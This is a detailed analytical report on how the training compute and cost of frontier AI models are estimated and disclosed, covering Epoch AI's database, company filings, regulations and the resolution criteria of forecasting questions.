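The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 185 million H100-hours. Epoch AI puts the rental price at $1.50 to $3 an hour, with a middle value of $2.12, so the run cost about $390 million by the rental convention. The price is uncertain by a factor of 1.41 either way, which adds to the uncertainty about the number of chips and the length of the run. Utilisation doesn't affect this estimate, because a rented chip costs the same however well it runs. The resulting 80% range is $205 million to $751 million, a factor of 1.91 either way.

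That calculation is possible only because the chips and days are known separately. Someone who has only the range in FLOP must divide by an uncertain utilisation again, which widens the cost range to $187–825 million. Estimates from benchmark scores have the same problem. Cost figures for closed models are therefore a little less certain than compute figures, even if everyone accepts rental prices as the right basis for cost.

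Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, which fits this result. For Grok 4, it assumed a 90% chance that the price of a chip-hour was between $1.90 and $2.20, a much narrower range, so almost all the uncertainty in that cost estimate must come from the number of chip-hours.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database of AI models is the main public collection of such estimates. By November 2026 it listed over 3,700 models from the 1950s onwards, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page that uses its data. Epoch AI flags a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, gathered many citations, had more than a million monthly users, was historically important or cost over a million dollars to develop. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Epoch AI says that major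 models should appear in the database within two weeks of release, but an entry doesn't have to include a compute figure.

Epoch AI labels each entry by its precision, defined as a 90% confidence interval. A "Confident" estimate uses specific technical details from a reliable source, such as a developer's statement that it trained on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. A "Likely" estimate uses a sound method, but its inputs come from a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre. A "Speculative" estimate is a best guess, based for example on the compute of models with similar abilities. The table applies the labels to an estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure for Grok 4. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

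| Label | Error factor | Range for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Chance of exceeding 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 | 15% |
| Likely | 10 | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^27 | 31% |
| Speculative | 31 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | 37% |

RAND mentions a fourth rating, "Unknown", for which Epoch AI's documentation gives no error factor.

The labels are less exact than they appear in the table. Each label describes the most uncertain of three figures (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model with well-known compute can have a poor label because its parameter count is unknown. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has a separate set of labels and puts GPT-4 in the middle category, "Low-precision". The compute field includes fine-tuning in the description that Our World in Data reproduces,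 but excludes it in Epoch AI's own documentation.

### Revised and missing entries

Epoch AI revises its estimates as it learns more and warns that Speculative ones "may change substantially". Its *Changelog* covers documentation and data layout. It records, for instance, that the confidence labels became 90% intervals in June 2024. It doesn't record changes to individual models, so readers have to compare old copies of the data to trace those. The table compares the mid-2025 list with the ranking of the eight largest runs that *Power & grid demand* showed in June 2026. The June 2026 figures come from exponents rounded to one decimal place and may be off by about 12%.

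| Model | Mid-2025 (FLOP) | June 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | not listed | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | not listed | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | not in the top eight |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | not in the top eight |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no figure | not in the top eight |

The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose about sixfold and crossed 10^26. The old figure, which apparently came from benchmark scores, is far below the range in the worked example, and the new one is within it. Claude Opus 4 would still rank fourth with its old estimate, so Epoch AI has probably lowered or withdrawn that estimate, unless the copy is incomplete.

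Grok 3's two figures are easier to understand. Elon Musk said that its pre-training took ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies 3.0 × 10^26 for Grok 3, close to the newer figure. Musk also suggested that xAI's new supercomputer was closer to fifteen times as powerful as the old one, which would give 4.5 × 10^26, close to the older figure. The 200 million GPU-hours reported by R&D World would yield 2.1–3.6 × 10^26 at the usual utilisation, which supports the newer figure.

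The other two entries in the June top eight with figures near 4 × 10^25 were Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Ultra and Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra were the remaining two, at about 5 × 10^25. The list included no flagship model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. Those models almost certainly took more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so they were probably missing because Epoch AI had no estimate for them.

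Epoch AI's summary of 22 September 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but it may have been out of date. It gave the size of the largest known data centre as 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the size that the dashboard gave for Colossus 2 six weeks later. However, Epoch AI published no new estimate of a training run between 4 November and 3 December. It tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks in that period, but seems to have published no compute figure for either.

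### How accurate the estimates are

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method. Epoch left out models whose compute it knew, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared its estimates for the omitted models with the known values. For the second half of the table, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
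|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

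The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high. Errors of this size are tolerable when ranking models that differ by a factor of ten, but much too large when deciding whether a model crossed a threshold close to its estimate.

The test probably overstates the method's accuracy. Every model in it came from a developer that publishes its compute, and the largest took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. The relationship between compute and test scores may be different for closed models. The revision to GPT-4.5's estimate suggests that it is, since a sixfold error is larger than any in the table, although the higher figure is also an estimate.

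A better test would be for a developer to publish the compute of a closed frontier model after outsiders had estimated it, but there seems to be no clear case of this. Some developers have given partial hints. Inflection, a smaller AI company, said that its Inflection-2.5 model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 is right. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 for the earlier Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that the better model took at least as much. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10^25, about 19% above Epoch AI's estimate. The closeness of the two figures may be only weak support for the estimate, because OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's compute and Inflection may simply have used another outsider's estimate.

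Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that the training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That corresponds to about 25 million H100-hours, or $50 million at $2 an hour, which is consistent with Amodei's statement. But if "a few" can mean anything from two to nine, any estimate between about 1.4 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP would also be consistent with it.

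Without disclosures, nobody can check whether Epoch AI's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Even if ten disclosures in a row fell inside their intervals, the true rate could be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. The error factors of 3, 10 and 31 are the judgement of careful researchers, and forecasters should treat them that way. Agreement between outside estimators is weaker evidence than it appears, because they often start from the same leaks and remarks by executives, and if those are wrong, all the estimates will be wrong.

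### Three models where the projection had thirty

In May 2025, Epoch AI published a median projection of about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The June 2026 copy of the ranking in its database contained three models above that threshold, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, all released in the first seven months of 2025.

Epoch AI began its projection by forecasting the size of the largest run from investment in hardware, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It assumed that other models would be distributed below that maximum in the same proportions as since 2010, then sampled the number of models it expected each year, which grew by 18% annually. Each base model counts once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model. The projection covers only models that would have a compute estimate, so if developers disclose less, it will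 be too high even if they train as many large models as expected.

In 2025 much of the shortfall was probably real. Epoch AI found that most leading models stayed below three times GPT-4's compute, or 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 has an estimate of about that size, which is too low for it to be counted. Companies had also become warier of very large runs. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to such a run, Transformer reported. Missing estimates could still explain the whole shortfall in principle. If Claude Opus 4 and all eight models without figures on the mid-2025 list had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the count would have been twelve. But that list included o3, which Epoch AI elsewhere gives as an example of a model below three times GPT-4's compute.

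The same explanation doesn't work for 2026. If the compute used in the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, six times the largest estimate in the database. Developers' spending shows no sign of a slowdown that could explain this gap. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour, which is 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, where disappointing progress stops investment from growing, about ten models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

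Epoch AI's comments support the same conclusion. In September 2025 it expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, reasoning that the quick gains from scaling up post-training on small models couldn't last much more than a year. In July 2026 it described recent frontier training as involving around 10^26 operations. At least one of the year's flagship models has very likely crossed the threshold, since their developers can do so cheaply.

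Slower growth therefore probably explains much of the gap up to the end of 2025, and missing estimates probably explain most of the gap that has opened since. The database can't show how many 2026 models belong above the threshold. A forecaster asked for Epoch AI's count on 1 January 2027 should expect a number much closer to three than to thirty. If the question is how many such models developers have trained, the forecast should be higher and its range much wider.

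## Which sources can stand in for missing developer data

When a developer publishes no figure, a question writer can look beyond Epoch AI's database to stock-market filings, legally required reports, court records, press leaks and executives' remarks for information about the resources used in AI training. The filings became far more useful in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed its accounts to investors. But few of these sources give a figure for a single training run, so the question writer has to decide which shortcomings to accept.

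### Five tests

A source can reliably stand in for a developer's own figure if it passes five tests:

1. It measures the quantity that the question asks about.
2. Forecasters can read it as well as the resolver.
3. It will exist on the resolution date and contain the figure.
4. Its publisher explains how it arrived at the figure.
5. Its publisher gains nothing from a particular answer.

An authoritative source that still exists on the resolution date can fail the third test if it has a reason to keep quiet. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a contract on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm it, citing national security, and the site resolved the contract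 as No. Developers also have commercial reasons not to confirm details of their training runs.

Gil also describes a market that failed the fifth test. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket wagered on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was the change in his account's total, so deleting tweets lowered it. During a livestream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He deleted so many that at least one bettor made $30,000 and another lost $15,000. A market on the largest training run has the same weakness if a single post from an executive can settle it.

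### Technical reports and executives' remarks

A technical report that gives the training compute usually passes the first, second and fourth tests. Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, for example, were detailed enough for outsiders to check one estimation method against another. The third test is harder to pass, because nobody can know when a question opens whether the developer of the largest model will publish such a report.

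Executives talk about the largest models but seldom specify what their remarks cover. Dario Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent with compute estimates that differed by more than a factor of four. Elon Musk's two comments about Grok 3 implied figures that differed by half. Neither specified which stages of training he meant.

The setting of a remark also affects how much weight it deserves. In the United States, investors can sue a company over a material falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files to sell shares. An executive of a private company takes a much smaller risk by rounding up a figure on a podcast. Even so, a remark can be enough to resolve a threshold question if it includes a number far above the threshold. "More than 3 × 10^27 operations" would settle a question about 10^27 under almost any definition of a run, while "ten times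 our last model" would only be an input to an estimate.

### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts, which can separate computing from other expenses. The first useful examples came from MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax reported $140.6 million of cloud costs "related to training" for 2024 and $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025.

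Those amounts cover much more than final training runs. MiniMax includes experiments with model designs, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes under the same heading, but records the cloud costs of serving customers separately. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, so its cloud bill is close to complete. The $216 million that Denain and Wu report for Z.ai is a lower bound because, as they point out, it includes fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of hardware that Z.ai owns or leases.

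A resolver should read the company's filing even when a careful analysis of it exists. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute from October 2024 to September 2025. In the company's accounts, $141 million is the amount for calendar 2024, and spending in the later window comes to about $180 million. Their conclusion that final runs took 22.6% of the spending is probably unaffected. They estimate that one video model cost $18 million, or about 40% of the cost of all final runs, which implies a total of about $45 million for those runs. That is much closer to 22.6% of $180 million (about $41 million) than to 22.6% of $141 million (about $32 million). But anyone who used their article to resolve a question about spending in that window would report a figure 22% too low.

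Later filings may contain less detail than a prospectus, the document a company publishes when it first sells shares. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research and development costs of $296.9 million, up from $124.3 million a year earlier. The company attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training, but gives no separate amount for them in its discussion of the results. If training made up the same 79% of research and development costs as in the first nine months of 2025, it cost about $235 million. A forecasting question that depends on an annual training figure therefore needs a rule for resolving it if the company stops publishing that figure.

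Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026, is the first from an independent frontier developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* called it the clearest view yet of how such companies pay for their models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, after allowing up to $640 million for free use of its models. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

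Applying the shares that Denain and Wu found at other companies to the $5.93 billion gives a rough range for final training runs. The table assumes $2 per H100-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip.

| Share going to final runs | Spending in six months | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (OpenAI, 2024) | $570 million | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | $1.3 billion | 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
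| 100% | $5.93 billion | 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

These totals cover every final run in the half-year, so the largest run took less. But newer chips do more operations per dollar than an H100, so using them would raise every row. The accounts don't rule out an Anthropic run above 10^27 FLOP, but they don't show that one took place. Claims of a much larger run are easy to reject, because a run of 10^28 FLOP in that half-year would have required computing at less than half the price the table assumes, as well as all of Anthropic's research spending.

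Companies also control the timing of their filings. Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) dates the submission to 1 June, nearly five months before the public version. The US securities regulator lets a company keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. OpenAI has also filed confidentially, but it has postponed its listing to 2027, so its accounts may not be public in time for questions that resolve that spring.

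Suppliers' filings can disclose information that a developer hasn't published. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Its filing revealed that Anthropic had a contract to buy computing from xAI, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month, before Anthropic's own accounts were public (Smalera 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). At $2 per H100-hour, that sum would rent enough chips to complete about 9 × 10^26 FLOP each month. A supplier usually can't say how a customer uses the chips, so its filing is evidence only of capacity.

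### Laws that require reports about compute

Several governments have asked developers for training compute, but none of the main laws makes them publish it.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to supplying the missing data. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and training time, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Some open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The Act's voluntary code of practice provides a standard form for the documentation. If a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or its provider learns that it will, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

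The public sees much less. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include their compute. A listed model may also have used less than 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can designate models below that threshold on other grounds. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the official template has them report the amount of data in ranges too broad for the operation-counting formula.

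Even if the AI Office released its figures, they might not match those in Epoch AI's database. The Act's introductory text counts computation used to generate synthetic data and fine-tune the model before release. The Commission's guidelines also accept estimates that the provider believes are accurate within 30%. That margin is much smaller than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates, so the regulator probably has much better data than any forecaster.

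The United States briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training, or plans to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 101,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, but it never completed the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were for the government, so forecasters lost little direct evidence, but the revocation ended the main way US officials could have confirmed a figure.

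California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they release such a model, they must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to state how much compute was used. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill defined covered models partly by a compute cost above $100 million, but the final law follows California's approach and doesn't require developers to publish their compute either.

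These state laws can still help resolve questions about how many models exceed a compute threshold. If a developer states that a model is a "frontier model" as SB 53 defines the term, it has in effect confirmed that the model's training used more than 10^26 operations. A resolver counting models above that threshold could accept such a statement in place of a compute figure. A safety report alone is weaker evidence, because many developers published such reports before the law required them and may do so for smaller models.

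### Court records

Lawsuits can force a company to produce internal documents, and witnesses face penalties for lying. So far the best-known AI cases have revealed more about training data than about compute. In a copyright case that authors brought against Anthropic, a federal judge found in June 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

If Anthropic had trained on all seven million books, at 100,000 tokens each, they would have supplied 700 billion tokens, about 5% of the 15 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. That figure is of little use for estimating the size of the whole training set. The ruling is strong evidence on the point the parties disputed, but they had no reason to argue about the rest of the data or the number of chips. Courts also let companies file commercially sensitive documents under seal. A question writer can't predict which figures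 a case will make public, so court records are better used to supplement other sources than as the only source.

### Press reports and repeated figures

Some press reports about AI companies' finances have proved accurate even though they relied on unnamed sources. On 20 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a confidential draft of Anthropic's accounts for the first half of the year. The draft showed revenue of about $16.3 billion, compute spending of nearly $9 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026). Six days later the public filing gave $16.286 billion, $8.945 billion and $80.748 billion, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The journalists had read a document prepared by the company's own staff, so their report deserved more trust than a rumour about the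 size of a training run.

Reports based on projections have been somewhat less accurate. Epoch AI took its 2025 spending figures for Anthropic, including $4.1 billion for training, from The Information, a technology news outlet. They gave a compute total of $6.8 billion, about 7% below the $7.3 billion that Freedom Bunker gives from a leaked draft of the accounts. Epoch AI also put Anthropic's total expenses at $9.7 billion, but the leaked draft showed revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss above $8 billion, which implies expenses above $12.6 billion. Part of that larger gap exists because Epoch AI started from a loss that left out items such as depreciation.

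Reporters can get very different figures from the same filing. In October, Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank. The lowest outside estimate is in the title of Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. MarketWatch got up to $807 billion by combining firm commitments with spending that might never happen, according to IBTimes UK. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic amended the filing to give a total of $895 billion through 2045, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*. All four outside estimates were too low. Three were close to $800 billion because they added up the same list of deals, and Tom's Hardware had noted that the filing mentioned other deals without describing them.

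The $6.8 billion estimate for 2025 spread in a similar way. Epoch AI built it on The Information's reporting, and the investment site Longport then presented it as the latest data from Epoch AI. Both therefore relied on The Information, though a reader who saw all three publications might think each had established the number independently.

Miscounting evidence in this way can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a run passed 10^27 FLOP. A report then appears that is three times as likely if the run passed the threshold as if it didn't. The forecaster should multiply the odds of 30 to 70 by three, which raises the probability to 56%. Three independent reports of the same strength would raise it to 92%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the probability should stay at 56%.

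Most real sources are neither independent nor exact copies. If n estimates are equally precise and the errors of any two have correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Outside estimates of a secret run could easily be that closely related. A resolver should trace each figure to its origin before counting it, and treat figures with the same origin as one.

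University research needs the same check. In 2024 Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field, estimated that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million. This matches the rental estimate of about $80 million from Cottier and colleagues but doesn't confirm it, because the AI Index prepared its cost estimates with Epoch AI. Academic work is most useful for explaining its methods, including what a cost covers and how wide the errors are. However, it usually appears too late to cover the newest model, and researchers rarely commit to updating their figures.

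### Epoch AI's funders and clients

Epoch AI's database passes more of the five tests than any other source. It is public, documented and regularly updated. It has one serious flaw, the missing entries for 2026 flagship models, and a minor one, the unclear boundary with fine-tuning.

The database's survival depends heavily on one funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. About 96% of the money with a stated amount, or $47.8 million, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The database will therefore very probably still exist when questions about 2027 resolve, but its survival is less certain for questions about 2035.

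Epoch AI also does business with the companies whose models it measures. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and hired it for further work on the benchmark in 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned model evaluations, and Anthropic has commissioned a small pilot for a new benchmark. The EU's AI Office, which administers the 10^25 threshold, hired Epoch AI for technical consultations in 2026. Epoch AI also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

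Epoch AI seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes with a partner and commits to disclosing industry sponsorship. However, its contract with OpenAI prevented it from revealing who had funded FrontierMath until around the time OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI later accepted that this was a mistake and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributing mathematicians about the funding.

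None of the listed contracts with developers is for estimating training compute, and there is no sign that a client has influenced an estimate. Missing information is a bigger problem than favouritism, since the sixfold revision to the GPT-4.5 estimate is larger than any change a client could plausibly get away with requesting, and better information seems to explain it. The commercial ties matter more because few other groups publish estimates across the whole field. If Epoch AI made the same error for every closed model, there would be no rival database to check against. Resolution criteria can reduce the risk a little by requiring a published calculation for the entry that decides the question.

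### When the developer and the estimate disagree

RAND's question about 10^27 operations ranks a developer's statement above Epoch AI's estimate, and other question writers often use the same order. That order makes sense if the developer knows the true figure, has no reason to misstate it and is reporting the quantity the question asks about.

Developers usually do know. They have records of which chips they used and for how long, while an outsider may be working from a photograph of a roof. Suppose a developer's figure is accurate to a factor of 1.3, in line with the Commission's tolerance of 30%, and an outside estimate carries Epoch AI's "Confident" label, with an error factor of three. Weighting each figure by its precision on a logarithmic scale gives the developer's share as

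(ln 3)^2 ÷ ((ln 3)^2 + (ln 1.3)^2) = 0.95

A resolver who uses the developer's figure does almost as well as one who uses the best possible average of the available estimates, provided the figure comes from someone who has looked at the records. A chief executive speaking from memory may be less accurate than a careful outsider, and a spokesperson may be repeating a figure from the press. Even a company's own accountants rely partly on judgement when they divide its total compute among research, training and serving.

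The assumption that developers have no reason to misstate the figure is weaker. A company raising money may want to appear to have the biggest run, while one promoting its efficiency may want to appear to have the lowest training cost. Legal thresholds can also be a motive, since a developer with a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid duties under SB 53 by finding a way to count only 9 × 10^25. Even without lying, a company can choose which true number to publish or withhold an unflattering one, so the figures that developers volunteer are a biased sample. The risk is lowest in audited accounts and in reports to regulators that can impose fines, and highest in remarks made to promote a new model.

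The biggest problem is that companies define their figures differently. MiniMax counts experiments as training. DeepSeek's training cost figure for V3 leaves out earlier research. Anthropic's research spending includes its employees' use of Claude. Even if all three companies reported their figures accurately, a resolver who compared them would be comparing different things.

A large disagreement suggests that the two figures measure different quantities. For example, a "Confident" outside estimate might be 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP when the developer announces 3 × 10^26. If both refer to the same run and their stated errors are right, there is only about a 2% chance of a gap of five times or more in either direction. If the resolver had initially seen a 10% chance that the developer was counting something else, perhaps pre-training alone, and expected half of such cases to produce a gap this large,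 the probability of a mismatch rises to about 75%. Applying the precedence rule mechanically would mean using the developer's figure and resolving a question about 10^27 as No, even though the developer probably left out part of the run.

Giving the developer's statements precedence is still a good default because it is simple and predictable. It should apply only when the developer gives a number for the quantity the question defines, or the inputs to calculate one. The estimator should treat other statements as evidence. If the developer's number falls outside the 90% range of a published estimate, the resolver should find out what each figure includes before declaring an answer.

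### What each source is good for

No one has measured error rates for most of these sources, so the errors in the table are judgements based on the cases in this section and the comparisons of estimating methods.

| Source | What it can establish | Usual error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report with a compute figure | Compute of one named model | Small, but some stages may be missing | Deciding the answer when one exists |
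| Executive's remark | A rough size or a ratio to an earlier model | A factor of two or more, with unclear boundaries | Answering Yes when the number is far above a threshold |
| Securities filing | A company's total compute spending | Small for the total, large for any single run | Questions about annual spending, and ceilings on a run |
| Supplier's filing | Computing capacity that a customer has contracted | Small for the contract, unknown for its use | Checking whether a run was possible |
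| Report to a regulator | Compute, as the law defines it | Up to about 30% under EU guidelines | Little for now, because the public can't read it |
| Court record | The facts that the parties disputed | Small on those facts, with wide gaps elsewhere | Supplementing an estimate |
| Press report from a company document | Totals at the time of the document | A few per cent, until the company revises them | Spending questions before accounts are public |
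| Epoch AI's database | Estimated compute for many models | A factor of 3 to 31, with missing flagships | Default source when the developer publishes nothing |
| Academic estimate | How to define and calculate a cost | A factor of three or four for frontier models | Setting the method in the criteria |

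## Rules for missing, late and revised data

Even a good source may have no figure for the model that matters, or its publisher may release the figure late or revise it afterwards. Question writers can set rules for these cases in advance. The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote fairly detailed rules for its question on a 10^27 FLOP model, but they don't cover the case that now looks most likely.

### RAND's question clause by clause

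The question's title is about whether an entity will train such a model before 1 June 2027, but under the criteria a model counts only if its "Publication date" in Epoch AI's dataset is 31 May 2027 or earlier. A model that finishes training in May and comes out that autumn therefore doesn't count, even though it seems to fit the title.

The criteria also include filters for country. For U.S. entities, the country must be "exactly" the United States, and for other entities, the list of countries must not include the United States. A model from a joint American and French team would pass neither filter, so the administrators would have to decide whether it came from a "U.S. entity".

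A developer's direct statement about training compute takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate, but it may come after the question has been resolved. Suppose Epoch AI publishes an estimate of 1.2 × 10^27, the administrators declare Yes, and the developer then announces 7 × 10^26. The order of precedence suggests that the administrators should change the answer to No, but the criteria don't require them to reopen a resolved question.

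RAND ignores Epoch AI's confidence labels when it resolves a question. If the threshold is 10^27 FLOP, an estimate of 3 × 10^27 resolves the question as Yes whether its label is "Confident" or "Speculative". If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the run passed the threshold is 95% with the first label and 70% with the second. The label matters little for estimates close to the threshold, and at 1.1 × 10^27 the chances are 56% and 52%. Ignoring the labels is defensible because a low-confidence label may reflect doubts about something other than compute.

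If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate. If the estimate qualifies, they resolve the question as of the model's release date and don't score later forecasts. Suppose a model comes out on 1 December 2026 and the estimate follows on 1 March 2027. Backdating excludes three months of forecasts by people who had already seen the model and could work out its size from the same evidence as Epoch AI. It also denies credit to a forecaster who recognised on 2 December what the release meant and raised their forecast to 95%. That seems acceptable, because the question is about predicting the model before its release.

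The clause that voids the question if an earlier model proves to qualify has no time limit. The obvious candidate is Grok 4, which xAI released two months before the question opened and whose estimate would only have to double for it to qualify. Because the clause applies to the whole question, such a correction would also void every forecast about non-U.S. entities, even though Grok 4 is an American model.

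The fallback clause brings in experts if Epoch AI "is no longer providing estimates of training compute". That covers Epoch AI closing or giving up this work, but it doesn't clearly cover a case where Epoch AI still publishes estimates without having one for the largest model, as seems to be true of the flagship models of 2026.

An administrator who faces a missing estimate on 1 June 2027 could keep waiting, declare No because no accepted source shows a qualifying model, or stretch the expert clause to cover the gap. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that someone publishes a model above 10^27 FLOP in time and, if so, a 40% chance that an accepted source gives a qualifying figure. If a missing figure means No, the best forecast is 20%. If experts can also recognise models above the threshold that lack such a figure, and do so in 80% of cases, the best forecast is 44%.

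One more sentence in the criteria would fix this. It could say that the administrators will ask experts about any released model that has neither a developer's figure nor an estimate 90 days after the question closes.

### Manifold's questions

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually also resolves it. The Manifold question about a training run costing more than $1 billion accepts a developer's disclosure, a calculation by Epoch AI, or an academic paper with a credible estimate. It doesn't rank these sources, so one figure above $1 billion from any of them is apparently enough for Yes, even if every other estimate is below that.

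The question's clause on Epoch AI is oddly narrow because it requires the calculation to start from a "disclosed FLOP count", which the developers of the largest models rarely publish. Epoch AI based its $490 million estimate for Grok 4 on chip-hours, so an estimate of $1.1 billion made the same way might not count. The question also has no fallback clause, waiting period or rule for revisions.

The question's creator locked the wording before trading began and promised not to bet. Both are sensible precautions against a resolver bending the rules to favor their own bet, but locking the wording also prevents the creator from fixing a bad clause. The market's displayed probability of 55% is uninformative because the market had no traders.

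One of the dozens of yes/no questions in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is whether Epoch AI will estimate that a training run used more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Because the question is about what Epoch AI publishes, a missing estimate means No. The creator will accept Epoch AI's data "or some other official announcement by the org". The "org" is presumably Epoch AI, but a trader could take it to mean the developer. The creator will use their "best judgement" to resolve anything ambiguous around 1 January 2027.

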